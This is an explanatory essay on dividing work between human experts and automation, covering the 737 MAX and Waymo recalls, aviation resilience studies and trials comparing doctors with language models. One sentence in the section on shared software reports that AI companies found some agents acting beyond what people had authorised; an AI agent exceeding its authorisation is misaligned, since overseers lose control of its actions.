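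A false reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157, after another false reading set off MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault within seconds and switch off the motor MCAS used, but it had left MCAS out of the Lion Air pilots' manual.

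The Indonesian investigators found errors outside the cockpit as well. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and the mechanics who installed it did not notice. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had met the same fault, averted an accident by switching off the motor, and reached Jakarta safely. Their incomplete report left the mechanics and the next crew without the information they needed. Designers, technicians and the earlier crew therefore all contributed to an accident that was caused by automation and that the next pilots were unable to avert.

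Human drivers also make many mistakes, but they don't all make the same one. Suppose 3,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of misreading some unusual scene. If they all meet it, about 30 will get it wrong. If 3,000 identical cars replace them, and their shared software has a 1% chance of misreading the scene, the average is still 30 mistakes, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 3,000. A backup computer running the same software wouldn't help, because it would misread the scene too. Shared behaviour is also a concern outside transport. In 2026, AI companies reported that some of their software agents had acted beyond what people had authorised.

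Identical machines can also share a correction, as Defant argued. Waymo's robotaxis are a direct test of this, because they had been passing stopped school buses since well before the morning in Austin.

NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a robotaxi in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus. Waymo found a software problem that could make its cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. It had updated every car by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. No training could have reached 3,000 human drivers so fast. The company then formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, but the recall was a software change and didn't require a trip to the garage.

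The violations continued after the update. Waymo said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked the company to stop operating near schools while children were arriving and leaving.

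In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, points out that none of the incidents involved a collision and repeats that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. He could be right, but a fair comparison would also need to count how many stopped buses robotaxis and human drivers each encountered.

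On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although part of that period fell in the summer holidays and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation.

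Defant is right that a correction can spread quickly through a fleet, but a company can install an inadequate correction just as quickly, and finding the right one can take much longer. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. Until engineers find the right fix, the operator has to keep the fleet off the road or out of the air, or accept that every vehicle still has the fault.

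### Dividing the work between people and machines

A common way to choose what to automate is to give each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. The classic list of their strengths appeared in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to it, people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, while machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine work and doing many things at once. Engineers call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

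Some entries are out of date, since a driverless car now depends on recognising patterns. Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a deeper objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). They argued that automation changes what people do, whereas choosing tasks from a list assumes that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work as it was. Somebody has to set up the machine, interpret its messages and decide when to overrule it, and a list of what people did before includes none of these tasks. Robotaxis, for example, created a job in which someone in Michigan tells a car in Texas whether a school bus has its lights on.

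Dekker and Woods also criticised the model by Parasuraman and colleagues, which seems a little harsh, because the model came with much the same warning. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines could work together. That's a good question, but it's harder to turn into a specification. Somebody still has to decide whether the driver or the computer applies the brakes, and it helps to know which reacts faster.

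Assuming that everything else stays the same can also make automation look worse than it is. In 2017, Wróbel and colleagues reviewed 100 accident reports and considered what would have happened if each ship had been unmanned. They concluded that collisions and groundings would be less common, but damage would be harder to assess and control after an accident. Hoem and colleagues object that the study imagined the same ships without their crews, whereas builders would design an unmanned ship quite differently.

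The accident formula has the same weakness if someone fills it in with figures from today's ships. An unmanned ship with more reliable engines would need fewer rescues, so S would be smaller. It might also depend on a satellite link that today's crews can manage without, which would make n larger.

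## What skilled operators prevent that accident records miss

Nobody has a reliable count of the accidents that operators avert. Aviation is the best place to look for one, because airlines record much of what their aircraft do and some put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Even there, according to *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, a NASA and FAA simulator study, the widely accepted view that good pilots are critical to safety "cannot be verified", because there is little or no data on how many accidents crews avert.

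### Why ordinary success goes unrecorded

In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a set of NASA slides, Holbrook (2019) argues that decisions about safety rest on a small and unrepresentative sample, because investigators mostly study flights that went wrong. As an example of the result, he cites Uber, which wrote in 2016 that air taxi operators who wanted the safest possible service would look for "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible". Uber may turn out to be right, but Holbrook points out that it had assumed people make flying less safe.

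Reporting forms add to the problem. Holbrook's team reviewed the schemes that airlines and regulators use to classify events and found detailed codes for errors but few for recoveries. NASA's own database of voluntary safety reports had only four codes for something a controller did well, such as separating traffic. A survey of tower controllers yielded 16 more, including correcting a pilot who had misheard an instruction and cancelling a take-off clearance.

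Accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether a change has worked. Holbrook estimates that in a system with one fatal accident per ten million flights, the effect of a change can take up to six years to appear in the statistics. By then so much else has changed that nobody can say what caused the improvement.

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, proposed studying what goes right as well as what goes wrong. He describes four abilities that let people keep an operation going when conditions change. The examples here come from the interviews that Holbrook's team held with pilots and controllers:

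- *Anticipate*, or know what to expect. A pilot suspects that the aircraft ahead will be slow to leave the runway and prepares to abandon the landing.
- *Monitor*, or know what to look for. A pilot notices that the controls feel heavier than usual, which might mean that the fuel is unevenly distributed.
- *Respond*, or know what to do. A pilot lets the autopilot fly while dealing with another problem.
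- *Learn*, or know what has happened before. A pilot passes a thunderstorm on the upwind side because experience suggests it.

Operators say they use these abilities often. In the controller survey, 92% said they adapted in this way at least once a day, and 75% said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions their written procedures didn't specify.

In *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations*, Billman, Hobbs and colleagues asked airline pilots 49 questions about the descent and landing of their most recent flight. One group had 25 paid participants, nearly all of whom responded. The other had 65 unpaid captains who check other pilots' flying, and only about 22% of those invited took part. The pilots said that about 21% of the flights were not "textbook", meaning they had to think beyond standard procedures. One pilot had to cope with a late change of runway,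 and another was following an aircraft that was slow to clear the runway. Neither flight sounds close to disaster, but both needed somebody to notice and adjust.

Such surveys show what operators believe they do. The researchers worried that questions might be leading, that pilots might misremember, and that they might give the answers they thought were desirable. They also wondered whether some pilots were repeating ideas from their training. In a follow-up talk, *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, they still recommended surveys as a cheaper way to reach many pilots than interviews or observers.

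### From one flight in five to 157,000 to one

Observations of ordinary flights provide firmer evidence. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written by specialists from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, universities and the pilots' union, uses data from 9,155 such flights around the world. Trained observers sat in the cockpit and noted threats, errors and how the crew responded. They recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of the flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned.

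The sample is large, and the observers recorded what they saw at the time. But the group did not say how serious the malfunctions were, so the 20% could include many trivial faults. The group also reviewed 20 major incidents and 26 accidents involving the systems that control an aircraft's path. Malfunctions figured in over half of the incidents, which the group regards as cases where pilots managed the danger, but in only 15% of the accidents. This difference suggests that pilots often keep malfunctions from leading to accidents, but the review also found errors in manual flying in more than 60% of the accidents.

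Holbrook used the 20% in a thought experiment:

1. From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents.
2. By the usual estimate, human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of accidents. At 80%, that makes 310.
3. Subtracting the accidents leaves 243,999,612 flights that ended without one.
4. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of those, they did so on 48,799,922 flights.

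Dividing the last number by 310 gives about 157,000, a ratio Holbrook's slides don't include. He wanted to show that anyone who studies only the 310 ignores nearly everything people do to keep flights safe, and the numbers support that.

NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) goes further, stating that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for every human error that contributed to an accident. ALPA, the pilots' union, published the NASA team's article in its magazine alongside its case against smaller cockpit crews. The claim had by then changed from crews managing malfunctions to crews saving flights.

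### A malfunction handled is not an accident averted

Airliners carry spare systems because parts fail, and the working group itself notes that most malfunctions don't lead to an accident or even an incident. The ratio therefore depends on what share of those 48.8 million flights would have ended in an accident without the crew's intervention, which nobody has measured. If the share is one in 1,000, crews averted about 48,800 accidents, or 157 for each of the 310 accidents that involved human error. If it is one in a million, they averted about 49, far fewer than the 310.

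The ratio also rises for reasons unrelated to skill. If aircraft began to malfunction on 40% of flights and crews coped just as well, the ratio would double. The method would also overstate automation's contribution. An autopilot corrects small deviations on almost every flight, but nobody would count each of those flights as an accident that the autopilot averted.

Crews cause some of the problems they fix. In the observers' records, crews caught 52% of their errors in using automated systems before anything further went wrong. Catching these errors takes skill, which is a reason to value good pilots over poor ones. It is a much weaker reason to prefer pilots to machines, because a machine that didn't make those errors wouldn't need anyone to catch them.

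The argument for human expertise is stronger where the crew had no checklist, because a computer might have followed a checklist too. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 had an upset near Perth after a software fault let the flight computer and autopilot use data from a sensor already known to be faulty. The manuals had no specific instructions for this, so the crew had to work out a response. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that many of the major incidents it reviewed were of this kind, and that some airlines and manufacturers feared more complex electronics were making such incidents more common.

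A sound estimate would need to establish what would have happened in each case if the operator had not intervened. It would also need to specify who or what would have acted instead. A comparison with having nobody fly the plane does not help anyone decide whether to automate, because practically all of the 244 million flights would have crashed.

Suppose that two kinds of failure each occur 10,000 times. The numbers of accidents are invented:

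| Who responds | Accidents from failure A | Accidents from failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 |
| The crew | 1 | 1 |
| The proposed machine | 3 | 40 |

The crew averts 49 accidents from failure A and 49 from failure B. Replacing the crew would add only two accidents from failure A, but 39 from failure B. In the accounting formula, q would be about 0.96 for failure A and 0.2 for failure B. Even an accurate count of averted accidents wouldn't show this difference.

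### Attempts at a fair comparison

A simulator can repeat a failure with different people in the cockpit. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes a NASA and FAA experiment with 36 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. The pilots flew from Denver to Albuquerque in a normal pair, in a pair with one pilot resting, or alone. The researchers introduced six kinds of problem, including a fuel leak, unreliable airspeed readings and a rudder control that moved by itself.

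All the pilots landed safely, even when flying alone. But when something failed, pilots flying alone had a much heavier workload, and they dropped tasks and left out steps. Pairs used checklists more consistently and could draw on both pilots' experience, such as one pilot's knowledge of a suitable airport nearby. Most participants considered it unacceptable to handle failures alone, though they had a professional interest in the answer.

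The experiment measured what a second pilot adds. It didn't test replacing either pilot with a machine, and the simulated cockpit had no new technology to help a pilot flying alone. It was also far too small to measure rare accidents. Even 100 safe landings in a row would be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%, which no airline could accept.

Flight recordings provide more cases. Holbrook's team took 1,000 flights, half of which had been going too fast at 1,000 feet, and used an algorithm to find warning signs earlier in the descent. They then looked for flights that had shown those signs but reached a normal speed. In one example, the pilot had traded height for speed early, which left room to slow down later by adding drag. Because similar flights had ended up too fast, this is better evidence of an averted problem than a count of malfunctions. However, the only problem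 studied was excess speed, and the team said it needed to know more about the circumstances.

Stewart and Matthews, in *Resilient Strategies in Commercial Aviation*, propose comparing flights on which crews used a strategy with flights on which they didn't. Their examples come from simulated flights behind large aircraft, which leave turbulent air in their wake. One crew asked to fly a mile to one side and met no turbulence. Another asked to slow down and met turbulence anyway. The researchers recorded the first as a success, but without a comparison nobody knows whether there was any turbulence to avoid. They say they still have to validate the method with real flights.

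### Who saved the aircraft?

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), written for the US transport department, examines 14 accidents that crews kept from being worse. It separates routine flying and checklists from two more demanding kinds of action: adapting a procedure to circumstances, and solving a problem that had no procedure. For instance, when a British Airways 777 lost power in both engines just before landing at Heathrow in 2008, the captain partly retracted the flaps. This reduced drag enough for the aircraft to clear an array of antennas before it hit the ground short of the runway.

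The study shows what good crews can do, but not how often they do it. The researchers took most of their cases from an FAA collection of lessons from accidents and the pilots' union's awards for airmanship, and deliberately left out the crews' mistakes. After part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in 1988, the pilots landed it on Maui. But the NTSB found that they had descended faster than was wise for a damaged aircraft, which the study mentions only as an example of what it excludes. All 14 events are already in the accident records, so they add nothing to a count of the saves those records miss.

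Sarter and colleagues also compare similar failures that had different outcomes. In one case, TransAsia flight 235 crashed in Taipei in 2015 after one engine lost power and the captain shut down the working one. The crew's response turned a manageable malfunction into an accident.

US Airways flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson, and Qantas flight 32 show how hard it is to assign credit. The Qantas flight, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010. Four minutes after take-off, an engine blew apart, and the debris damaged the wing, fuel system, hydraulics and brakes.

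| | US Airways 1549 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised | Chose the river and landed on it without power | Used the two outer engines for balanced thrust and an inner one to control speed |
| Adapted from procedures | Started the auxiliary power unit long before the checklist called for it | Stopped moving fuel between the wings; let passengers off by stairs instead of slides |
| Trained | Tried to restart the engines | Shut down the failed engine; worked through checklists for about 50 minutes; lowered the landing gear by the emergency method |
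| Done by automation | Kept the aircraft from stalling; limited how far the nose could rise | Listed the failures; flew part of the approach; calculated the landing distance |
| Luck | Daylight, calm water, ferries nearby | Five pilots in the cockpit, plenty of time and fuel |

The captain of flight 1549 made its most important decision when he chose to ditch in the Hudson, which the NTSB concluded gave the people aboard the best chance of surviving. He also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, early enough to keep the flight-control protections fully working. The NTSB also found that these protections helped him, although one feature of the software made the impact harder.

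When the NTSB had pilots repeat the emergency in a simulator, those who turned back immediately reached a runway at LaGuardia in seven of 13 attempts. An attempt delayed by 35 seconds, to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, ended in a crash. A computer might have turned back much sooner than that, but it might still have failed to reach the runway, as six of the 13 immediate attempts did, and crashed in a crowded city. The captain's choice was sound for a human pilot, but that doesn't prove that every automated alternative would have killed people.

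On Qantas 32, the aircraft displayed 137 alerts, and the pilots had to decide which ones mattered. One pilot went into the cabin and saw fuel leaking from the wing, which made the crew more sceptical of the computer's fuel instructions. The landing software could not produce an answer until the pilots told it that the runway was dry. It then predicted that they would stop with 100 metres of runway to spare, and they stopped with 150. The autopilot disconnected twice during the approach, the second time at about 800 feet, and the captain flew the rest by hand.

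A machine that followed each instruction as written would presumably have kept transferring fuel despite the leak, although nobody has shown that this would have caused a crash. The machine would also have needed some way to see the wing. This flight supports the case for human judgement more strongly than the Hudson landing does, because the crew corrected the automation several times. But two of the five pilots were there only to check the others, and an ordinary crew would have had fewer people to share the work.

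### When coping hides the fault

The main objection to studying what goes right is that it is hard to measure, and some of the best criticism comes from researchers in the field. Billman and colleagues question whether anyone can measure resilience, and suggest that their survey may work better as a prompt for discussion than as a measure. Kiernan, Cross and Scharf interviewed airline pilots for *Developing a Taxonomy for Success in Commercial Pilot Behaviors* and found that Hollnagel's four abilities covered the behaviour the pilots described, but overlapped. A pilot who listens to the radio and slows down early is monitoring, anticipating and responding at once, so two researchers could easily classify the same act differently.

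Knowing the outcome can distort judgements of safe flights as well as crashes, because a poor decision can look skilful if it ended well. Holbrook warns that current methods don't distinguish behaviour that helps from behaviour that merely comes before a safe landing. Abandoning a take-off, for example, may be excellent judgement or an overreaction. Risk analysts quoted in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) say that near misses "may masquerade as success" and breed complacency. An airline that congratulates its crews on every narrow escape may stop looking for the causes.

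Operators may still avert many accidents, but a large number of saves can be a sign of bad design as well as of good operators. In Dallas, for example, the published arrival route required aircraft to cross a point called DELMO at 11,000 feet. Stewart and Matthews found from radar tracks that many crossed at 10,000 or 12,000 feet instead, probably because controllers were keeping them clear of other traffic. One crew descending to 11,000 feet near that point reported a collision warning to climb. The published altitude later changed to 12,000 feet, which made the human workaround part of the procedure. Before that change, an automated aircraft that followed the chart exactly would have needed somebody to notice that the chart was the problem, but afterward it would not.

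## Whether experts, models or both together decide better

The second premise of the expertise argument is that machines would not avert accidents as well as operators do. Aviation has few direct tests of this premise because no airline lets a computer choose where to land a crippled airliner and compares its choice with a captain's. Medicine has many more because researchers can give the same case notes to doctors, to a computer model, and to doctors who may consult the model, and can usually check the answers against a known diagnosis.

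### When experience produces skill

This section is about how well people decide, which isn't the same as how senior they are. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when experience makes people better at deciding. Klein had spent much of his career studying firefighters and others whose quick decisions were usually good. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out, but the training school's results showed that his forecasts were almost worthless. The two men expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

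Klein's colleagues had usually identified experts by asking members of a profession who their best practitioners were, while Kahneman's had judged practitioners against the best forecast a formula could make from the same information. An experienced clinician can easily pass the first test and fail the second. The second is more useful for deciding whether to automate, because the alternative to the clinician is then a machine rather than a less experienced colleague.

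They concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for certain cues to indicate reliably what is going on, and the professional must have practiced in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback.

A fireground commander usually meets both conditions. Fires follow physical regularities, and a commander who misjudges one soon finds out. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of one plausible action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. They could do this because they had learned from more than a decade of real and imagined fires. The method would be less reliable in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding on its steel, because commanders have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

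An anaesthetist is in a similar position. A patient's blood pressure and oxygen level respond to a change of drug within minutes, and monitors display both. But some patients have a dangerous inherited reaction to anaesthetic gases that many anaesthetists never see, and routine practice doesn't prepare them for it. Radiologists get much worse feedback than either. A radiologist who misses a tumour on a mammogram may hear about it two years later, or not at all.

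Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible because history depends on too many accidents. If they are right, replacing forecasters with computers won't help much.

Prompt feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

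Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. The captain who landed on the Hudson had long experience of flying but no practice at ditching. Klein stresses that true experts notice when a case is unfamiliar and start to think it through, while Kahneman stresses that people often bring confidence they earned on other tasks to the unfamiliar one. Both happen, and the two men agree that how certain a person feels is a poor guide to whether that person has the skill the case requires.

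### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those made by formulas, on matters ranging from students' grades to patients' violence. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that covered 136 comparisons between formulas and clinicians, most of them from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 and clinicians in only eight, while the other 65, nearly half, showed no difference.

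Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the formulas' advantage to consistency. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, and used it to judge new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The clinicians had roughly the right method but didn't apply it consistently.

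On this account, formulas should easily outperform people in two situations. The first is when cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently, as when a bank tries to identify the few borrowers who will default. The second is when the work is so predictable that an occasional lapse of attention is enough to make people do worse, as with the automatic trains at airports. When cues are strong and feedback is good, people generally find the cues. Kahneman and Klein know of no clear case in this research of clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used.

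A useful formula also needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions, and a damaged airliner offers little of that. These results are also dated because the old formulas combined a few measurements chosen in advance, while current models can read a whole medical record. These models may be less consistent than the formulas, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

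Defenders of experts reply that people notice rare facts that a formula lacks. In the standard example, which Meehl himself gave, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better.

Experts sometimes use cues that a model lacks. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Through careful interviews, researchers identified a range of signs the nurses were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then taught these signs to new nurses. Once people can describe a cue, engineers may also be able to add it to a model, so the experts' advantage may not last.

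Experts also miss rare findings, especially when they are looking for something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla the size of a matchbox. Shin tested language models for a similar weakness with 64 written cases, each pairing a lung nodule with something more urgent, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models mentioned the urgent finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8 to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

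Shin generated these cases from templates and used other language models as judges. One leading model in his wider set of seven did report such dangers without being asked. Still, the preprint gives a reason to doubt that a model that does well on its assigned task will also notice dangers it was not asked to look for.

### What a team has to get right

If experts and models miss different things, it makes sense to use both. Complementarity means that a human and a machine together do better than either does alone. Doing better than the human alone isn't enough, because the machine alone might do better still.

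Suppose an expert and a model each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The model gets 100 wrong and the expert gets 150 wrong, including 40 that both get wrong.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 790 | 110 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 40 |

The expert and the model disagree on 170 cases, of which the model gets 110 right and the expert gets 60 right. If the team keeps every answer they agree on, it makes 40 errors plus one for each disagreement it settles wrongly. A team that always followed the model would settle 110 disagreements correctly and make 100 errors, the same as the model alone. To do better, the team has to settle more than 110 of the 170 disagreements correctly, or about 65%.

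Tossing a coin would settle about 85 cases correctly and leave 125 errors, fewer than the expert's 150 but more than if the expert were left out.

Each time the expert overrules the model, the team makes one error fewer if the expert is right and one more if the expert is wrong. The team therefore makes fewer errors than the model alone only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. In the example, the expert disagrees with the model 170 times and is right in only 60 of those cases. Overruling it every time would lead to 50 more errors than using the model alone, so the expert needs some idea of which disagreements to insist on.

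Doctors seem to have some idea when to accept a model's advice, but perhaps not enough to improve on the model's accuracy. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 answers that physicians gave first unaided and then with a model's advice. Physicians who were wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. At those rates, the team in the example would settle about 109 of the 170 disagreements correctly and make about 101 errors in all. It would be no more accurate than the model alone, though a good deal more accurate than the expert alone.

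### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that different kinds of scores could be compared. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. A team that tossed a coin to choose between the person's answer and the AI's would show the same pattern on tasks where the AI does better than the person.

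The average includes both gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but where the AI was better, it produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one research team. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

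In almost all the experiments, the AI gave its answer as advice and the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. The hotel review results fit this explanation well, since people's changes to the AI's answers must have created 40 more errors than they removed for every 1,000 reviews.

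This result complicates the case for keeping a human in charge as a safeguard. The safeguard works best while the human still makes better decisions than the machine. As the machine improves, giving the human the final say may begin to reduce accuracy, at least in the average case.

The type of task also made a difference. There were losses when people chose between fixed options and a small gain, which could have been due to chance, in creative tasks such as writing. Telling people how confident the AI was or explaining its answer made no reliable difference.

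Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether participants or the AI had been right. Participants learned the outcome in only ten studies. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, participants in the typical study had no opportunity to become experts on the AI, however much they knew about the task.

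Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 compared with the better of the two when given without feedback, and a gain of 0.30 when given with it, though the gain comes from only 24 results and the true effect could be zero. Berger and colleagues point out that no study had varied feedback at random, so something else about those studies might account for the difference. It is plausible that feedback makes explanations more useful, but this still needs to be tested in a proper experiment.

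### Doctors and language models

Early comparisons between language models and doctors favoured experienced doctors. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which models such as GPT-4 averaged 52.1% accuracy and expert physicians did 15.8% better. Newer results tend to favour the models.

KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* by researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital. They gave the records of past emergency patients to o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and to two experienced physicians. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that, with the information available when the 76 patients arrived, the model was right 67% of the time and the doctors 50 to 55%. With more detail, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70 to 79%. The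 model took the doctor's place only in a test on past records, and the researchers reject the idea that their findings justify replacing doctors.

Microsoft makes a stronger claim for a system that imitates a panel of specialists working through a case step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. It diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). The test was a simulation, and specialists would have been a harder benchmark because generalists ordinarily refer many such patients to them.

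Parsons (2026), in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*, accepts that models diagnose well but thinks doctors remain better at deciding what to do next. Parsons, a physician who studies such decisions, argues that familiarity with typical cases frees doctors to notice the symptom that doesn't fit, and that the best treatment depends on the individual patient. The evidence from written cases is against him. In the o1 study, the model scored 89% for its treatment plans and doctors scored 34%, according to Eastern Eye.

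But whoever writes a case has already picked out many of the details that matter. Even with the real emergency records, a nurse had seen the patient and decided what to put in the note. It no longer looks safe to assume that machines do worse than people at diagnosis from a written record, but these studies hardly test whether they do worse at working out what belongs in the record.

Giving doctors access to a model has had mixed results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some used GPT-4 and the usual references, and the rest used only the references. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such research, gives median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions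 that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

A second trial also tested advice on request, this time on questions of treatment. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised the scores of the physicians who used it by 6.5 percentage points, and that they took about two minutes longer per case. According to Cohen, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, those physicians did as well as the chatbot working alone, but no better. Two extra minutes matter little in a clinic but might be too long in a cockpit.

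Less experienced doctors tend to gain most from a model's advice. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* found that a model's support raised non-specialists' share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to about 85%, while expert specialists showed no clear gain. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then reconsidered them after seeing suggestions from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Intermediate physicians improved from 42% to 69% and senior ones from 59% to 83%. With advice, the intermediate group did better than the senior group did without it. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the cases twice.

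One trial does report complementarity. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Those using ChatGPT-4o named the right disease 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others, and also did better than ChatGPT-4o alone. This is a surprising exception to the pattern that a strong model does worse with a weaker human partner than alone. However, three cases are too few to give a good measure of the model's ability.

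### Designs that make better use of both

Most of these failures arise from the 170 disagreements between expert and model. In each one, the expert has to judge whether the model is wrong, usually without ever learning the outcome. Some experts defer to the model too readily, a tendency called automation bias, and others defer too rarely.

Making the advice more persuasive can lead people to accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a supporting citation raised physicians' adoption of correct advice from 34% to 77%, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. Offering more possibilities does not help much either. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found no clear gain in radiology cases from either a plain answer or a list of possible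 diagnoses.

A more promising design collects separate answers from the expert and the model before either is given the other's. The table of errors shows why. If an expert who sees the model's answer first goes along with 30 of the 60 mistakes they would otherwise have caught, the shared errors rise from 40 to 70. Discussing disagreements afterwards can't catch those 30 mistakes, because the expert and the model now agree on them.

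*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the teams could be due to chance. The order made no reliable difference, so seeing the AI's answer first may be less of a problem than feared.

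A rule, rather than the person, could also decide whom to trust. Suppose the model reports low confidence in 40 of the 170 disagreements and is wrong in 28 of those. A rule that follows the expert in those 40 cases and the model everywhere else corrects 28 errors and adds 12, so the total falls from 100 to 84. Berger and colleagues note that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements often beat both the human and the AI alone. The rule requires a model that is more likely to be wrong when it reports low confidence, and somebody has to check that this still holds when conditions change.

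A second check can also have a different task from the first. In 24 of Shin's cases, a separate model told to look for anything missing restored every finding that the first model had left out. A person could do the same job if they looked at the patient or the scan and not just at the first model's report.

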